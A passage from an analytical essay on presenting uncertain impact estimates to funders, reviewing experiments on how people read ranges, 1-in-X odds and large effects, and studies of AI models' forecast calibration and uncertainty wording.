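The range reduced trust in the number only slightly and had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague statement reduced both more. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

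These experiments were about present facts, while an estimate for B is about the future. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily COVID-19 deaths or a prediction for the following week. Adding a range did not significantly reduce trust in either figure. The prediction had a much wider range, from 371 to 1,081 deaths, because the team used real statistics to avoid misleading people during a pandemic.

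Averages can hide disagreement between readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier research in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

Some loss of trust in the number is also appropriate. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that a wider spread makes the central estimate statistically less informative. Readers should therefore trust the estimate of 10,000 lives for B less than the estimate of 2,000 for A, and an advisor shouldn't persuade them to trust both equally.

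But readers may not notice how wide a range is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, and neither change clearly affected how uncertain the figure seemed. They suggest that people had no context for judging whether a range was large. The original range extended only about 5 percent either side of the estimate, whereas the 75th percentile of B's estimate distribution is nine times the 25th. An advisor could provide context by showing the ranges for A and B side by side.

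Adding the word "estimated" to a figure did not make people see it as less certain, so "an estimated 10,000 lives" would probably have the same effect as "10,000 lives". Participants in the experiments answered questions about trust but did not have to make a decision based on the number. The sources they were asked about were human, such as civil servants and statisticians, so readers may react differently when an AI system admits uncertainty.

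### Adding the forecaster's confidence

An advisor that follows the IPCC's approach would give a probability and say how confident it is in the underlying evidence. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use both. Participants played a Red Cross manager deciding whether to send blankets to protect alpacas in Peru from freezing nights. Blankets cost $1,000 in game money, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost $6,000, so the best policy was to send them whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six.

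Participants first made decisions using only dot charts of the predicted temperature. They then saw similar charts with a note that the forecasters had high, medium or low confidence in the forecast. The instructions explained that confidence might be low because scientists had never made forecasts for that remote area. Nobody learned how well they had done until the end.

In the first experiment, the 90 participants took somewhat too many risks with only the chart. They sent blankets more readily when the stated confidence was lower, and with low confidence they were more cautious than the chart alone justified. About half changed their threshold by less than 1°F between no confidence rating and a low one, while 17 changed it by more than 2°F.

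A second experiment, with another 90 people, also varied the width of the distribution. On average, people became more cautious when the distribution was wider or the confidence lower, and the width had the larger effect. But when told that confidence was low, 32 to 41 percent of participants, depending on the width, took more risk than they had with no confidence rating. Participants' trust ratings rose and fell with the stated confidence but hardly changed with the width.

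The charts without ratings always came first, so practice or fatigue might explain some of the difference between them and the rated charts. This problem does not affect the comparison between the high-confidence and low-confidence charts, because they appeared in random order.

The right response is also unclear. Padilla and colleagues calculated the best policy assuming that the dot chart was accurate. If the forecasters doubted the chart, some extra caution was reasonable, but a reader cannot tell how much from the words "low confidence".

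For B, it is unclear even which way low confidence should move a funder. Being cautious about alpacas means spending money to protect them, but a cautious funder might choose A to avoid wasting $10 million or B to avoid a catastrophe. Low confidence should count against B if it means the estimate's error is larger than the advisor assumed. Under the narrower prior, increasing the error's standard deviation from a factor of ten to a factor of 100 would lower the adjusted estimate from 743 lives to about 470. But if the advisor has already allowed for the weak evidence, a funder who lowers the estimate again adjusts for it twice. The advisor should therefore add that its figure already includes the doubts behind the low rating, or say how much to subtract for them.

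### Much smaller odds and no feedback

The experiments differ from a decision about B in the size of the probabilities and in how much people can learn from results.

| Task | Chance at which the best choice changes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a bus | Varies, but one dot in 50 is a 2 percent chance | After every choice |
| Hiring a player | 74 percent | After every choice |
| Sending blankets | 17 percent | Only at the end |
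| Predicting inflation | No choice to make | One actual result per run |
| Choosing between A and B | 0.002 percent | Almost certainly none |

Fernandes and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other decisions, but only those in which people need to estimate the chance that an outcome falls in some range. They argue that dot charts and exceedance curves help people estimate probabilities accurately, and they see no obvious reason why this should be true only for buses.

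A risk-neutral funder choosing between A and B needs the mean, so that choice is not of that kind. Kale and colleagues also found that the best chart for estimating was not the best for deciding, which weakens the argument that reading a chart accurately leads to good choices.

The results about single numbers are more likely to apply to estimates for rare, very large payoffs. People who see little uncertainty in a bare inflation forecast have no obvious reason to see more in a bare estimate of lives saved. Giving a range also had only a small downside compared with a vague warning, across several topics and countries. But none of these experiments showed people a range spanning several factors of ten, and how people understand odds as small as 1 in 10,000 is a separate problem.

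Professional funders would probably read charts better than the volunteers did. In the Bank of England study, experts did better than the public, but the two groups ranked the formats similarly, and fan charts worked well for both. It is harder to tell how higher stakes would affect the results. Kale and colleagues paid bonuses of up to about $3 and warn that people may behave differently when lives or millions of dollars are at risk.

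Lack of feedback is probably the most serious difference. People who used the best bus displays improved by about 5 percentage points over the experiment, while people who saw only a single predicted time hardly improved. The final gap between the groups was also about 5 points, so much of the benefit of the charts may have come from practice.

Unlike the bus riders, a funder can't learn from practice with projects like B. After choosing 40 of them, it would have about a 1 in 250 chance of having seen even one success. If it relied on that experience, it would almost certainly conclude that such projects never work, even if each had been a better choice than A.

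## How people read small odds and large effects

A funder who almost never sees a project like option B succeed has to judge it from the numbers in the advisor's report. B's expected value combines a 1 in 10,000 chance of success with a benefit of 100 million lives. People often misjudge both small probabilities and very large benefits, and the way an advisor presents them can change the funder's decision.

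### 1 in 10,000 or 10 in 100,000

An advisor can write B's chance of success as 1 in 10,000, as 10 in 100,000 or as 0.01 percent. These are all the same number, but people tend to see a chance as larger when it is written as "1 in X". Psychologists call this the *1-in-X effect*.

In *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, Sirota and Juanchich tested whether the effect carries over into decisions, using three experiments with 1,912 UK adults in total. In one, people imagined they had booked a trip to Kenya and read that their risk of catching malaria was either "1 in 13" or "10 in 130". In the other two, they imagined that a doctor had recommended a steroid with a 5 percent risk of side effects such as depression and hallucinations. Some read this risk as "1 in 20", and others as "5 in 100" or "10 in 200". Everyone rated how likely the harm was and decided whether to cancel the trip or refuse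 the drug.

Across the three experiments, the 1-in-X format raised perceived risk by 0.36 standard deviations and multiplied the odds of cancelling or refusing by 1.32. If 30 percent of people would refuse a drug with a risk of "5 in 100", about 36 percent would refuse it when the risk was written as "1 in 20". Age, gender and education made no detectable difference.

The odds ratio was 1.45 for the malaria trip and 1.61 in the first steroid experiment, so the last experiment must have found a weaker effect than either. It used a more representative sample and asked people to decide on a separate page, after they had read the risk. That is closer to how a funder would use a report, so the effect on a real grant may be smaller than the average suggests.

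The effect also appears when people have money at stake. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave 1,039 people £1 each in a series of online studies. Participants could give up 5 pence for certain or enter a lottery with a 5 percent chance of losing the whole pound. Fewer chose the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The effect persisted when the certain loss was 6 pence, which made the lottery better on average, but disappeared at 7 pence.

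This suggests that the format matters mainly when two options are close. With a prior standard deviation of 0.75, B's adjusted estimate is 6 percent higher than A's 2,000 lives, so the wording of the odds could plausibly determine which option people choose. The wording is much less likely to change their choice when one option is five times better than the other.

For B, the effect would probably favour the long shot, because the odds describe a success instead of a harm. Pighin and colleagues cite a study in which more people wanted a lottery ticket with a "1 in 27" chance of winning than one with a chance of "37 in 1000". They also describe an experiment with real donations to two health campaigns. One campaign would cut a death rate "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667", and the other would cut it "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". The reductions are nearly identical, but the campaign described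 in the 1-in-X format attracted more donors and larger gifts, perhaps because 181 and 667 look further apart than 55 and 15.

*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of this research, drawing on 161 articles about health probabilities published up to 2020. Of the 22 reasonably credible findings on the 1-in-X format, 16 showed the effect, and the reviewers rated the evidence as strong. They found less evidence about what people then do. Only three techniques had at least moderate support for changing behaviour or intentions: the 1-in-X format, adding anecdotes, and describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss.

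Sirota and Juanchich conclude that medical communicators should avoid the 1-in-X format or at least use it cautiously. The guidance from Ancker and colleagues describes what each format does and does not rule any out. It also indicates that people react the same way to percentages and to rates such as "10 in 100", so an advisor that wants to avoid inflating B's odds can use either. Rates with a fixed denominator are also easy to compare. Readers can see that 10 in 100,000 is five times the break-even chance of 2 in 100,000 more easily than they can compare 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 50,000.

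It is unclear how far this applies to odds as small as B's, because most of the tests used risks of around 5 to 8 percent. The closest case that Pighin and colleagues mention is a study of tourists, who were less willing to visit a country where "1 in 3811" people had COVID-19 than one where "26 out of 100,000" did. A well-known bias also works in the opposite direction. People trying to draw a red jelly bean prefer a tray with 30 red beans out of 100 to one with 3 out of 10, apparently because 30 seems like more chances to win. This bias could make "10 in 100,000" look more promising than "1 in 10,000". Researchers have not yet established when each bias prevails.

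### Listing the routes to success

An advisor that explains its estimate may list the ways a project could succeed. This can make success seem less likely, even when the total probability is the same.

*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) investigated whether people judge an outcome to be less likely when its probability is divided among several causes, as Karmarkar and Kupor had reported a year earlier. In the main scenario, both groups of participants read about a 58 percent chance of getting a flea bite that causes an infection. One group read that the infection comes from one species of flea, while the other read a list of seven species, each responsible for 7 to 10 percentage points of the total. People who saw the list judged infection to be less likely, by 0.70 standard deviations in the largest of these experiments.

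Most people who saw the list still gave answers close to 58 percent. Much of the difference came from a minority who gave very low answers. Ingendahl and colleagues asked people to explain their reasoning and found that some had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the 58 percent in their explanations showed no reliable effect.

A pie chart of the seven probabilities reduced the effect to 0.23 standard deviations, and a practice problem that required people to add percentages eliminated it. These aids worked less well in other scenarios. When people read about 21 ways a vitamin deficiency could harm the immune system and had to work out the 96 percent total themselves, the effect was 1.39 standard deviations without a pie chart and 0.87 with one.

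The same mistake would distort the estimate for B much more. Suppose the advisor lists 100 separate ways of stopping a pandemic, each with a 1 in a million chance of working. These chances add up to 1 in 10,000, but a reader who averages them gets 1 in a million and values B at 100 lives. The advisor should therefore state the total chance next to the list.

These experiments used totals from 58 to 96 percent, so they don't show how people would read a list of tiny chances. A long-standing theory of probability judgment generally predicts the opposite effect, that an event seems more likely when people see the separate ways it could happen. A list could therefore make B look either worse or better than it is, which is another reason to give the total.

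### A thousand times the impact

B's expected value also depends on its enormous benefit. People value larger benefits more, but the value they assign grows much more slowly than the benefit.

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, measured sensitivity to impact among 191 employees of 22 US federal agencies whose work involves evidence about programmes. Each person read about six hypothetical programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one, from less than $1,000 to $1 billion. The descriptions varied in the number of people reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether the measured outcome was the final goal or only a step toward it. The highest-impact version of a programme had 1,000 times the impact of the lowest-impact version.

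Working out the impact requires several multiplications. Suppose an advertisement reaches a million people and persuades an extra 10 percent of them to click on it. If one in 100 of those people then joins a health group for a year, the programme's impact is

1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1 = 1,000 person-years.

Toma and Bell summarize the officials' answers with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the value people put on a programme when its impact rises by 1 percent. An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion to impact. The officials' elasticity was 0.33, so they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much, and one with 1,000 times the impact about ten times as much. *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, a summary by the US government office that hosted the study, the Office of Evaluation Sciences, reports that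 value rises by 33 percent when impact doubles. However, the increase is closer to 26 percent, because the elasticity is a slope on a logarithmic scale.

In a parallel experiment with 500 members of the US public, the elasticity was 0.21.

Toma and Bell tested two aids. One displayed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other divided each possible cost by the programme's impact and showed the result as an annual cost per person helped, which the officials could already have calculated from the numbers they had.

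In a combined analysis, the aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53. When Toma and Bell analysed the aids separately, the cost figure raised it by 0.20 and the side-by-side display by 0.26, a difference that could be due to chance. Members of the public also tried both aids at once, which worked better than either alone. The last two columns of the table apply each elasticity to a programme with 1,000 times the impact of another and to one with five times the impact, which is the ratio of B's raw expected value to A's.

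| Group and aid | Elasticity | Value at 1,000 times the impact | Value at five times the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, no aid | 0.33 | 10 times | 1.7 times |
| Officials, cost per person | 0.53 | 38 times | 2.3 times |
| Officials, side by side | 0.59 | 60 times | 2.6 times |
| Public, no aid | 0.21 | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| Public, cost per person | 0.38 | 14 times | 1.8 times |
| Public, side by side | 0.46 | 25 times | 2.1 times |
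| Public, both aids | 0.60 | 65 times | 2.6 times |
| Value in proportion to impact | 1 | 1,000 times | 5 times |

Officials' preferences may explain part of the weak response. For example, an official might value launching a new programme whatever its size. But preferences can't explain all of it, because the aids changed people's answers without giving them new information. Toma and Bell asked another 250 people how much a programme's value should rise when its impact rises tenfold, and the most common answer was tenfold.

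Evaluating B is most like the part of the task that required multiplying by a small probability, such as the 1 in 100 chance that someone who clicks goes on to join. Officials' elasticity for this feature was only 0.23, and the public's was 0.08. Among the public, the cost-per-person figure clearly improved the response to this feature and the side-by-side display did not, so doing the multiplication for readers seems to help most where it is hardest.

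This is a strong argument for giving B's expected value as well as its probability and payoff. Success in B would save 50,000 times as many lives as A. If officials' elasticity of 0.33 held over that range, which nobody has tested, they would value that success only about 36 times as much as A. Multiplying by 1 in 10,000 would then make B worth about seven lives to them. If they instead compared B's 10,000 expected lives with A's 2,000, they would value B about 1.7 times as much as A, so they would at least rank B first.

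A weak response to scale can be reasonable, because shrinkage also makes an adjusted estimate rise more slowly than the raw one. The elasticity is 0.2 under B's narrower prior and 0.5 under the wider one, so 0.33 would be reasonable for an estimate as uncertain as B's. But these officials were told to assume that each programme would work exactly as described. If they respond as weakly to reliable figures as to unreliable ones, they are not correcting for uncertainty.

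When the officials went back to judging a programme without an aid, they were no more sensitive to impact than before. An advisor would therefore have to include the comparison or the cost figure in every report.

### Charities judged alone and together

Donors show a similar pattern. A charity that saves five lives for $1,000 is hard to judge without knowing what other charities achieve, but most people feel able to judge one that spends 60 percent of its money on administration.

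In *The evaluability bias in charitable giving*, Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues (2014) asked 94 Americans how much of a hypothetical $500 they would donate. One charity saved more than twice as many lives per dollar as the other but had higher administrative costs. Some people saw only one charity. Those who saw the more effective one offered an average of $156, while those who saw the one with lower administrative costs offered $254. People who saw both offered an average of $310 to the more effective charity and $102 to the other.

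A follow-up with 201 people included two charities that both spent only 5 percent on administration. One saved five lives per $1,000 and the other saved two. When people saw just one of them, the number of lives saved made no detectable difference to their offers, which were $284 for the more effective charity and $316 for the other. When they saw both, they offered $358 to the more effective charity and $60 to the other.

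The groups were small and nobody gave away real money, so the exact amounts are unreliable, but the reversal fits well with Toma and Bell's larger experiments. Readers told only that B saves 10,000 lives in expectation have little basis for judging whether that is a lot, and showing A's 2,000 lives next to it gives them one.

To explain their results, Caviola and colleagues propose that people give more weight to whatever is easiest to evaluate. For B, that may be the 99.99 percent chance of failure, which sounds bad even with nothing to compare it to. A funder who reads about B on its own might therefore reject it for its odds and give little thought to the size of the benefit.

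### Large results look reliable

These aids make people respond more to the size of an estimate without making them pay more attention to its reliability.

*What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,713 US city and county employees. Each participant saw four tables that compared two hypothetical programmes to reduce evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. The tables described 15 randomly varied features of each programme and its evaluation, and participants chose which programme, if either, to recommend.

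| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 (not significant) |

People gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomized experiment. With everything else equal, they also rated a programme's evaluation as 0.33 standard deviations more trustworthy when the effect was large.

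The optimizer's curse is a reason to trust an unusually large estimate less. But a funder who reads that B saves five times as many lives as A may instead take the larger number as a sign that B's analysis is sound.

People were also over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. An advisor could correctly say that B lowers the chance of a catastrophic pandemic by about 0.17 percent of its current level or by 0.01 percentage points, but the first will probably make B look better.

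Fewer than 1 percent of the people Spohn and colleagues invited took part, so the sample may be unusual. The participants also chose among made-up programmes and had nothing to lose from a poor choice. But neither problem easily explains a gap as wide as 28 points versus 3 or 4.

### Good news and confidence intervals

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants revised an estimate instead of choosing a programme. The 400 participants were policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers recruited through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Each person estimated how much a cash-transfer or school-meals programme would raise school enrolment by spreading probability over a range of possible effects. They then saw invented results from two studies and gave a new distribution. The results were randomly better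 or worse than the person expected, and came with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none.

Vivalt and Coville used the two distributions to calculate how much weight each person gave to the new results. This is the weight in the shrinkage formula, which is 0 for someone who ignores the results and 1 for someone who adopts them completely. In the main analyses, people gave good news more weight than bad news. The difference was 0.17 when Vivalt and Coville excluded only the most extreme answers, but it was smaller and not statistically significant when they kept only weights between 0 and 1.

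The evidence that people neglect confidence intervals is weaker. Participants adjusted less for the width of the interval than someone following Bayes' rule would, but the shortfall was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

Vivalt and Coville simulated how both biases together could affect a typical participant who reads six studies of cash transfers. The participant would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, when the same evidence supports 4.1. Their 95 percent interval would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. They would therefore overestimate the gain modestly and be substantially overconfident in their estimate. Policymakers, aid staff and researchers did not differ reliably in either bias, although policymakers started with higher and more confident expectations despite knowing less about the programmes.

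People did give the intervals some weight. In another part of the study, 308 participants divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would take effect. Wide intervals reduced the share for cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, while results that were one percentage point better increased it by 7.1 points. When intervals were wide, some of the money moved from cash transfers to research, which is a sensible response to uncertainty.

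A separate online experiment with 877 people suggests that the way precision is presented affects how much people value it. Participants bid tokens for the results of a new study that could help them win a bonus. The ideal bid was about 40 tokens for the most precise study and about 5 for the least precise. People who saw confidence intervals bid about 22 and 17. When they saw equivalent sample sizes instead, they bid about 26 and 15, which is closer to ideal but still far too similar. They also bid more for a 99 percent interval than for the equivalent 95 percent interval, although the precision was the same.

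Sample sizes had little influence on the local officials surveyed by Spohn and colleagues, perhaps because the officials had at least 13 other features to consider. Reporting a sample size would be even less useful for B, which has no sample. The closest equivalent is the number of independent analyses behind the estimate, which may be one for B.

### One number and the doubt beside it

A single figure such as cost per life helps readers respond to scale, which matters greatly when one project might do thousands of times as much good as another. But they are likely to make too little use of a range printed next to that figure. The survey by Spohn and colleagues is the clearest evidence of this, because its participants saw the size and reliability of each effect in the same table. The table also put the programmes side by side, so comparison alone did not solve the problem.

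Underusing B's range could reverse the decision. If a funder with the narrower prior reads the range but treats the error as a factor of 2.5 instead of ten, B's adjusted estimate rises from 743 lives to about 2,800, and the funder wrongly chooses B. The bids in the online experiment suggest that people also treat precise results as less certain than they are. A reader who made both mistakes would think A's measured 2,000 lives and B's estimated 10,000 are closer in reliability than they are.

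One response is to include the uncertainty in the figure that readers use. Adjusting with the narrower prior raises B's estimated cost per life from $1,000 to about $13,500, so even a reader who ignores the range would choose A. Such a reader is also unlikely to discount the estimate again.

But a single adjusted figure doesn't show how much the result depends on the prior. Under the wider prior, B costs about $1,900 per life and is the better choice. An advisor that printed either figure with a range would be relying on the information that readers use least. It could instead print both adjusted costs next to A's $5,000, with the assumption behind each about how much such projects vary. Readers would then see the disagreement as a difference between two costs, which people notice more readily than the width of an interval. None of these experiments tested such a display.

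## How reliable AI systems' own estimates are

The adjusted costs for option B are based on the assumption that its estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten. The size of this error depends on the advisor, so an AI advisor needs evidence of its own accuracy to know how far to shrink its estimates. The table shows B's adjusted estimate for errors of different sizes, under the narrower prior (standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale) and the wider one (standard deviation of 1).

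| Standard deviation of the error | Lives saved by B, narrower prior | Lives saved by B, wider prior |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 4,200 | 9,000 |
| A factor of 3.2 | 1,970 | 7,770 |
| A factor of 10 | 743 | 5,323 |
| A factor of 100 | 470 | 3,650 |

A funder with the narrower prior should choose B only if the advisor's error is below a factor of about three. If the advisor's estimates are also regularly too high or too low, it should correct that bias before shrinking them toward the prior. Random error and bias both do more damage when the advisor screens thousands of ideas and reports the best.

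### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting questions are the most direct test, because their answers become known. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. The questions came from Kalshi, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Every model received the same news reports and the current market prices.

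One of their measures was *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. They sorted forecasts into bins by stated probability and compared the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The average gap was about four percentage points for both GPT-5 (0.042) and Claude Sonnet 4 (0.041), and about seven for the market's prices (0.069).

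These results are good, but the conditions were easy for an advisor. The models had access to the market's estimates, and 76 percent of the events were sports. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) excluded sports, weather and cryptocurrency. On 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.104, more than twice its error on the Kalshi events. The models' forecasts were overconfident, with probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

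*CHAIN* (2026), a forecasting paper from September, still describes overconfidence as persistent and widespread, and says it varies by subject and type of question, but it bases this on studies from 2024 and 2025. The strongest current models are newer than any model in these tests and may well be better calibrated.

A consistent bias is fairly easy to correct when there are enough past questions. Dai and colleagues trained a small language model to adjust larger models' forecasts, using the outcomes of 7,824 earlier questions and human forecasts on them. This reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027, while Platt scaling, a much simpler statistical correction, reduced it from 0.104 to 0.034.

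But a correction that works on one set of questions can fail on another. When Dai and colleagues applied their corrections to a separate set of Kalshi questions, Platt scaling raised the calibration error of the model Qwen3-32B from 0.097 to 0.148, while their own method lowered it to 0.059.

Tiny probabilities cause a further problem. The version of Platt scaling that Dai and colleagues used replaces a forecast *p* with

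1 / (1 + exp(−(*c* + *dp*))),

where past questions determine the constants *c* and *d*. When *p* is close to zero, *dp* almost vanishes and the result depends only on *c*. If the correction turned a forecast of zero into 5 percent, it would also turn both 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million into about 5 percent. Option B would then appear to save five million lives. The formula may be perfectly sensible for the questions that produced it, but those questions contain no information about how to treat odds like B's.

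Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability is perfectly calibrated if that probability matches the overall share of events that happen. The *Brier score* reflects both calibration and how well a forecaster tells likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. After correction, Claude Sonnet 4 was better calibrated than the human crowd, whose calibration error was 0.055, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.125 compared with the crowd's 0.061. Part of that gap may be due to timing, because the Polymarket prices in the crowd data run until each market closes.

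An advisor could try to report how uncertain it is about each forecast, so that the funder knows how much to shrink the forecast. Dai and colleagues found that models' stated confidence predicted their errors poorly. The variation between repeated forecasts from the same model was more informative, though less so among the most uncertain questions. If an advisor labels B's odds "high confidence", the funder therefore has little reason to assume a smaller error.

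### How many questions it takes to check 1 in 10,000

The best-calibrated model in Yang and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10 percent or above 90 percent. This is reassuring for everyday forecasts, but the result for probabilities below 10 percent groups estimates of 1 in 10,000 with estimates of 1 in 11.

The Brier score is nearly as insensitive to such differences. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is worse than the best possible by (*q* − *p*)². Forecasting 1 in 100 for an event with a true chance of 1 in 10,000 worsens the expected score by only about 0.0001. The difference between GPT-5 and the market was 0.003, about 30 times as large but still within the margin of error. For B, the same mistake would raise the estimated expected value from 10,000 lives to a million.

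Suppose a funder collects 500 resolved questions about independent events, and the advisor gave each event odds of exactly 1 in 10,000. If each event has probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* events happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For these 500 events, that chance is 95 percent if the advisor is right, 61 percent if the events are really ten times as likely, and 99 percent if they are five times less likely, at B's break-even odds of 1 in 50,000. In all three cases, the funder will probably see no events and learn almost nothing about the advisor's accuracy.

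The funder needs about 3/*p* questions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one event. That is 30,000 questions when *p* is 1 in 10,000, and more demanding checks require more.

| What the funder wants to know | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the events are at least ten times as likely as stated | About 3,000, if none of the events happens |
| Whether the odds are 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way | About 92,000 |
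| The true odds to within about a factor of two | About 100,000 |
| The true odds with a standard error of 10 percent | About 1,000,000 |

The second row matters most for B, because it is the difference between a project worth five times as much as A and one worth the same. Yang and colleagues' test would not be enough to check it, although the test's 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no questions, which is close to the number needed. Many of the questions were linked, such as whether each team would win the same championship, and they would all count only if the advisor gave every one odds of 1 in 10,000.

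The questions would also have to resemble B. An advisor could do very well on 100,000 questions about whether absurd events will happen next week and still be wrong by a factor of 100 about a pandemic project.

Researchers can measure tiny probabilities with far fewer trials when they can rerun the process. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. Importance sampling with an unsafe version of the model let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and introduces a new scoring rule because they span so many orders of magnitude. Both methods need a model that can produce answers on demand,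 so they can't be used to estimate the chance of a pandemic in the next ten years, which nobody can rerun.

An advisor can instead test its record on the larger probabilities that make up B's odds. For example, the 1 in 580 chance of stopping a pandemic might combine a 1 in 5 chance of a working product, a 1 in 5 chance of adoption and a 1 in 23 chance of success after that. If the advisor had given odds of 1 in 5 on 500 questions that have since resolved, the funder could estimate how often such events actually happen, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

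This is much better than testing the final figure, but small biases multiply. If the 5.8 percent chance of a pandemic and the three other probabilities were each 1.5 times too high, B's odds would be about five times too high, and B would be worth slightly less than A. There may also be no record to test for the last step.

### Panels of simulated experts

Some of the numbers in B's estimate can never be checked. If no pandemic comes, nobody will learn whether the project would have stopped one. For questions like this, risk analysts often use the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's views and then revise their estimates.

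Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced human experts with panels of AI models playing different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Because the quantities they wanted to estimate have no known answers, they first tested the panels on a substitute task. They gave a panel of five the success rates of various AI agents on a set of cybersecurity problems and had it estimate the hidden success rate of another agent.

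Panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had average errors of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on the three sets of problems, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the visible results. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the problem sets, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, so the panels were using information about the agents instead of just extending a pattern in the numbers.

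An error of five percentage points is small for a success rate of 40 percent, but it would make an estimate of B's odds useless. An advisor that reported 5 percent instead of 0.01 percent would be wrong by less than five points but would overstate B's value by a factor of 500. The panels also had results from similar agents. On one set of problems, their largest errors came when the hidden agent had done better than every agent they were shown. Estimating B's odds requires extrapolating much further.

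The panels' uncertainty ranges were less reliable than their central estimates. The ranges contained the true success rate in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the problem set. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals.

They also compared the AI panels with human experts on questions that have no known answer. In one study of how much AI would help people develop malware, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from a human panel's by an average of 5 percentage points. A second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points, so agreement with one group of experts is weak evidence of accuracy. The models and humans disagreed more about distant or open-ended quantities. For the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2050 under high warming, both AI panels gave a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human figure. For 2300, the two AI medians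 differed by a factor of 2.6.

Estimates of physical quantities can disagree this much even after decades of observations, so a factor of ten does not seem too pessimistic for a guess like 1 in 580.

Adding more simulated experts would not reduce the error much. In a study of ransomware risk, different specialists played by the same model initially disagreed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same specialist played by different models disagreed by 4.8. After the panels discussed their answers, the gap between specialists shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models shrank only to 4.4. Five specialists played by one model who agree after a discussion may therefore represent little more than that model's opinion. Lorenz and Fritz recommend disagreement between models, and between panelists before the discussion, as better signs of uncertainty.

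In the ransomware study, AI specialists also made a mistake that would be disastrous when estimating the payoff of a long shot. The briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the size of the payment when a victim pays, but four of the five specialists in each AI panel started by multiplying the two numbers, which gives $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median.

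An advisor could make the same mistake when a program asks it how many lives B would save if B succeeded. If the advisor multiplied by the chance of success before answering 10,000, the program would multiply by 1 in 10,000 again and value B at one life. Lorenz and Fritz found the ransom error by reading the models' reasoning, which is a good reason to record how an advisor reached each input.

### Putting uncertainty into words

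Even an advisor with accurate numbers may describe them badly. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (July 2026), Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil gave nine models lists of 100 probabilities, presented as another system's predictions of a flood or a cancer diagnosis. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

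The main score, from 0 to 1, measured whether a model used stronger phrases for larger quantities, with a penalty for leaving phrases unused. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its choices closely matched what experts take the phrases to mean. For uncertainty, it scored 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how spread out the numbers were. Giving them the relevant statistics directly did not help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words.

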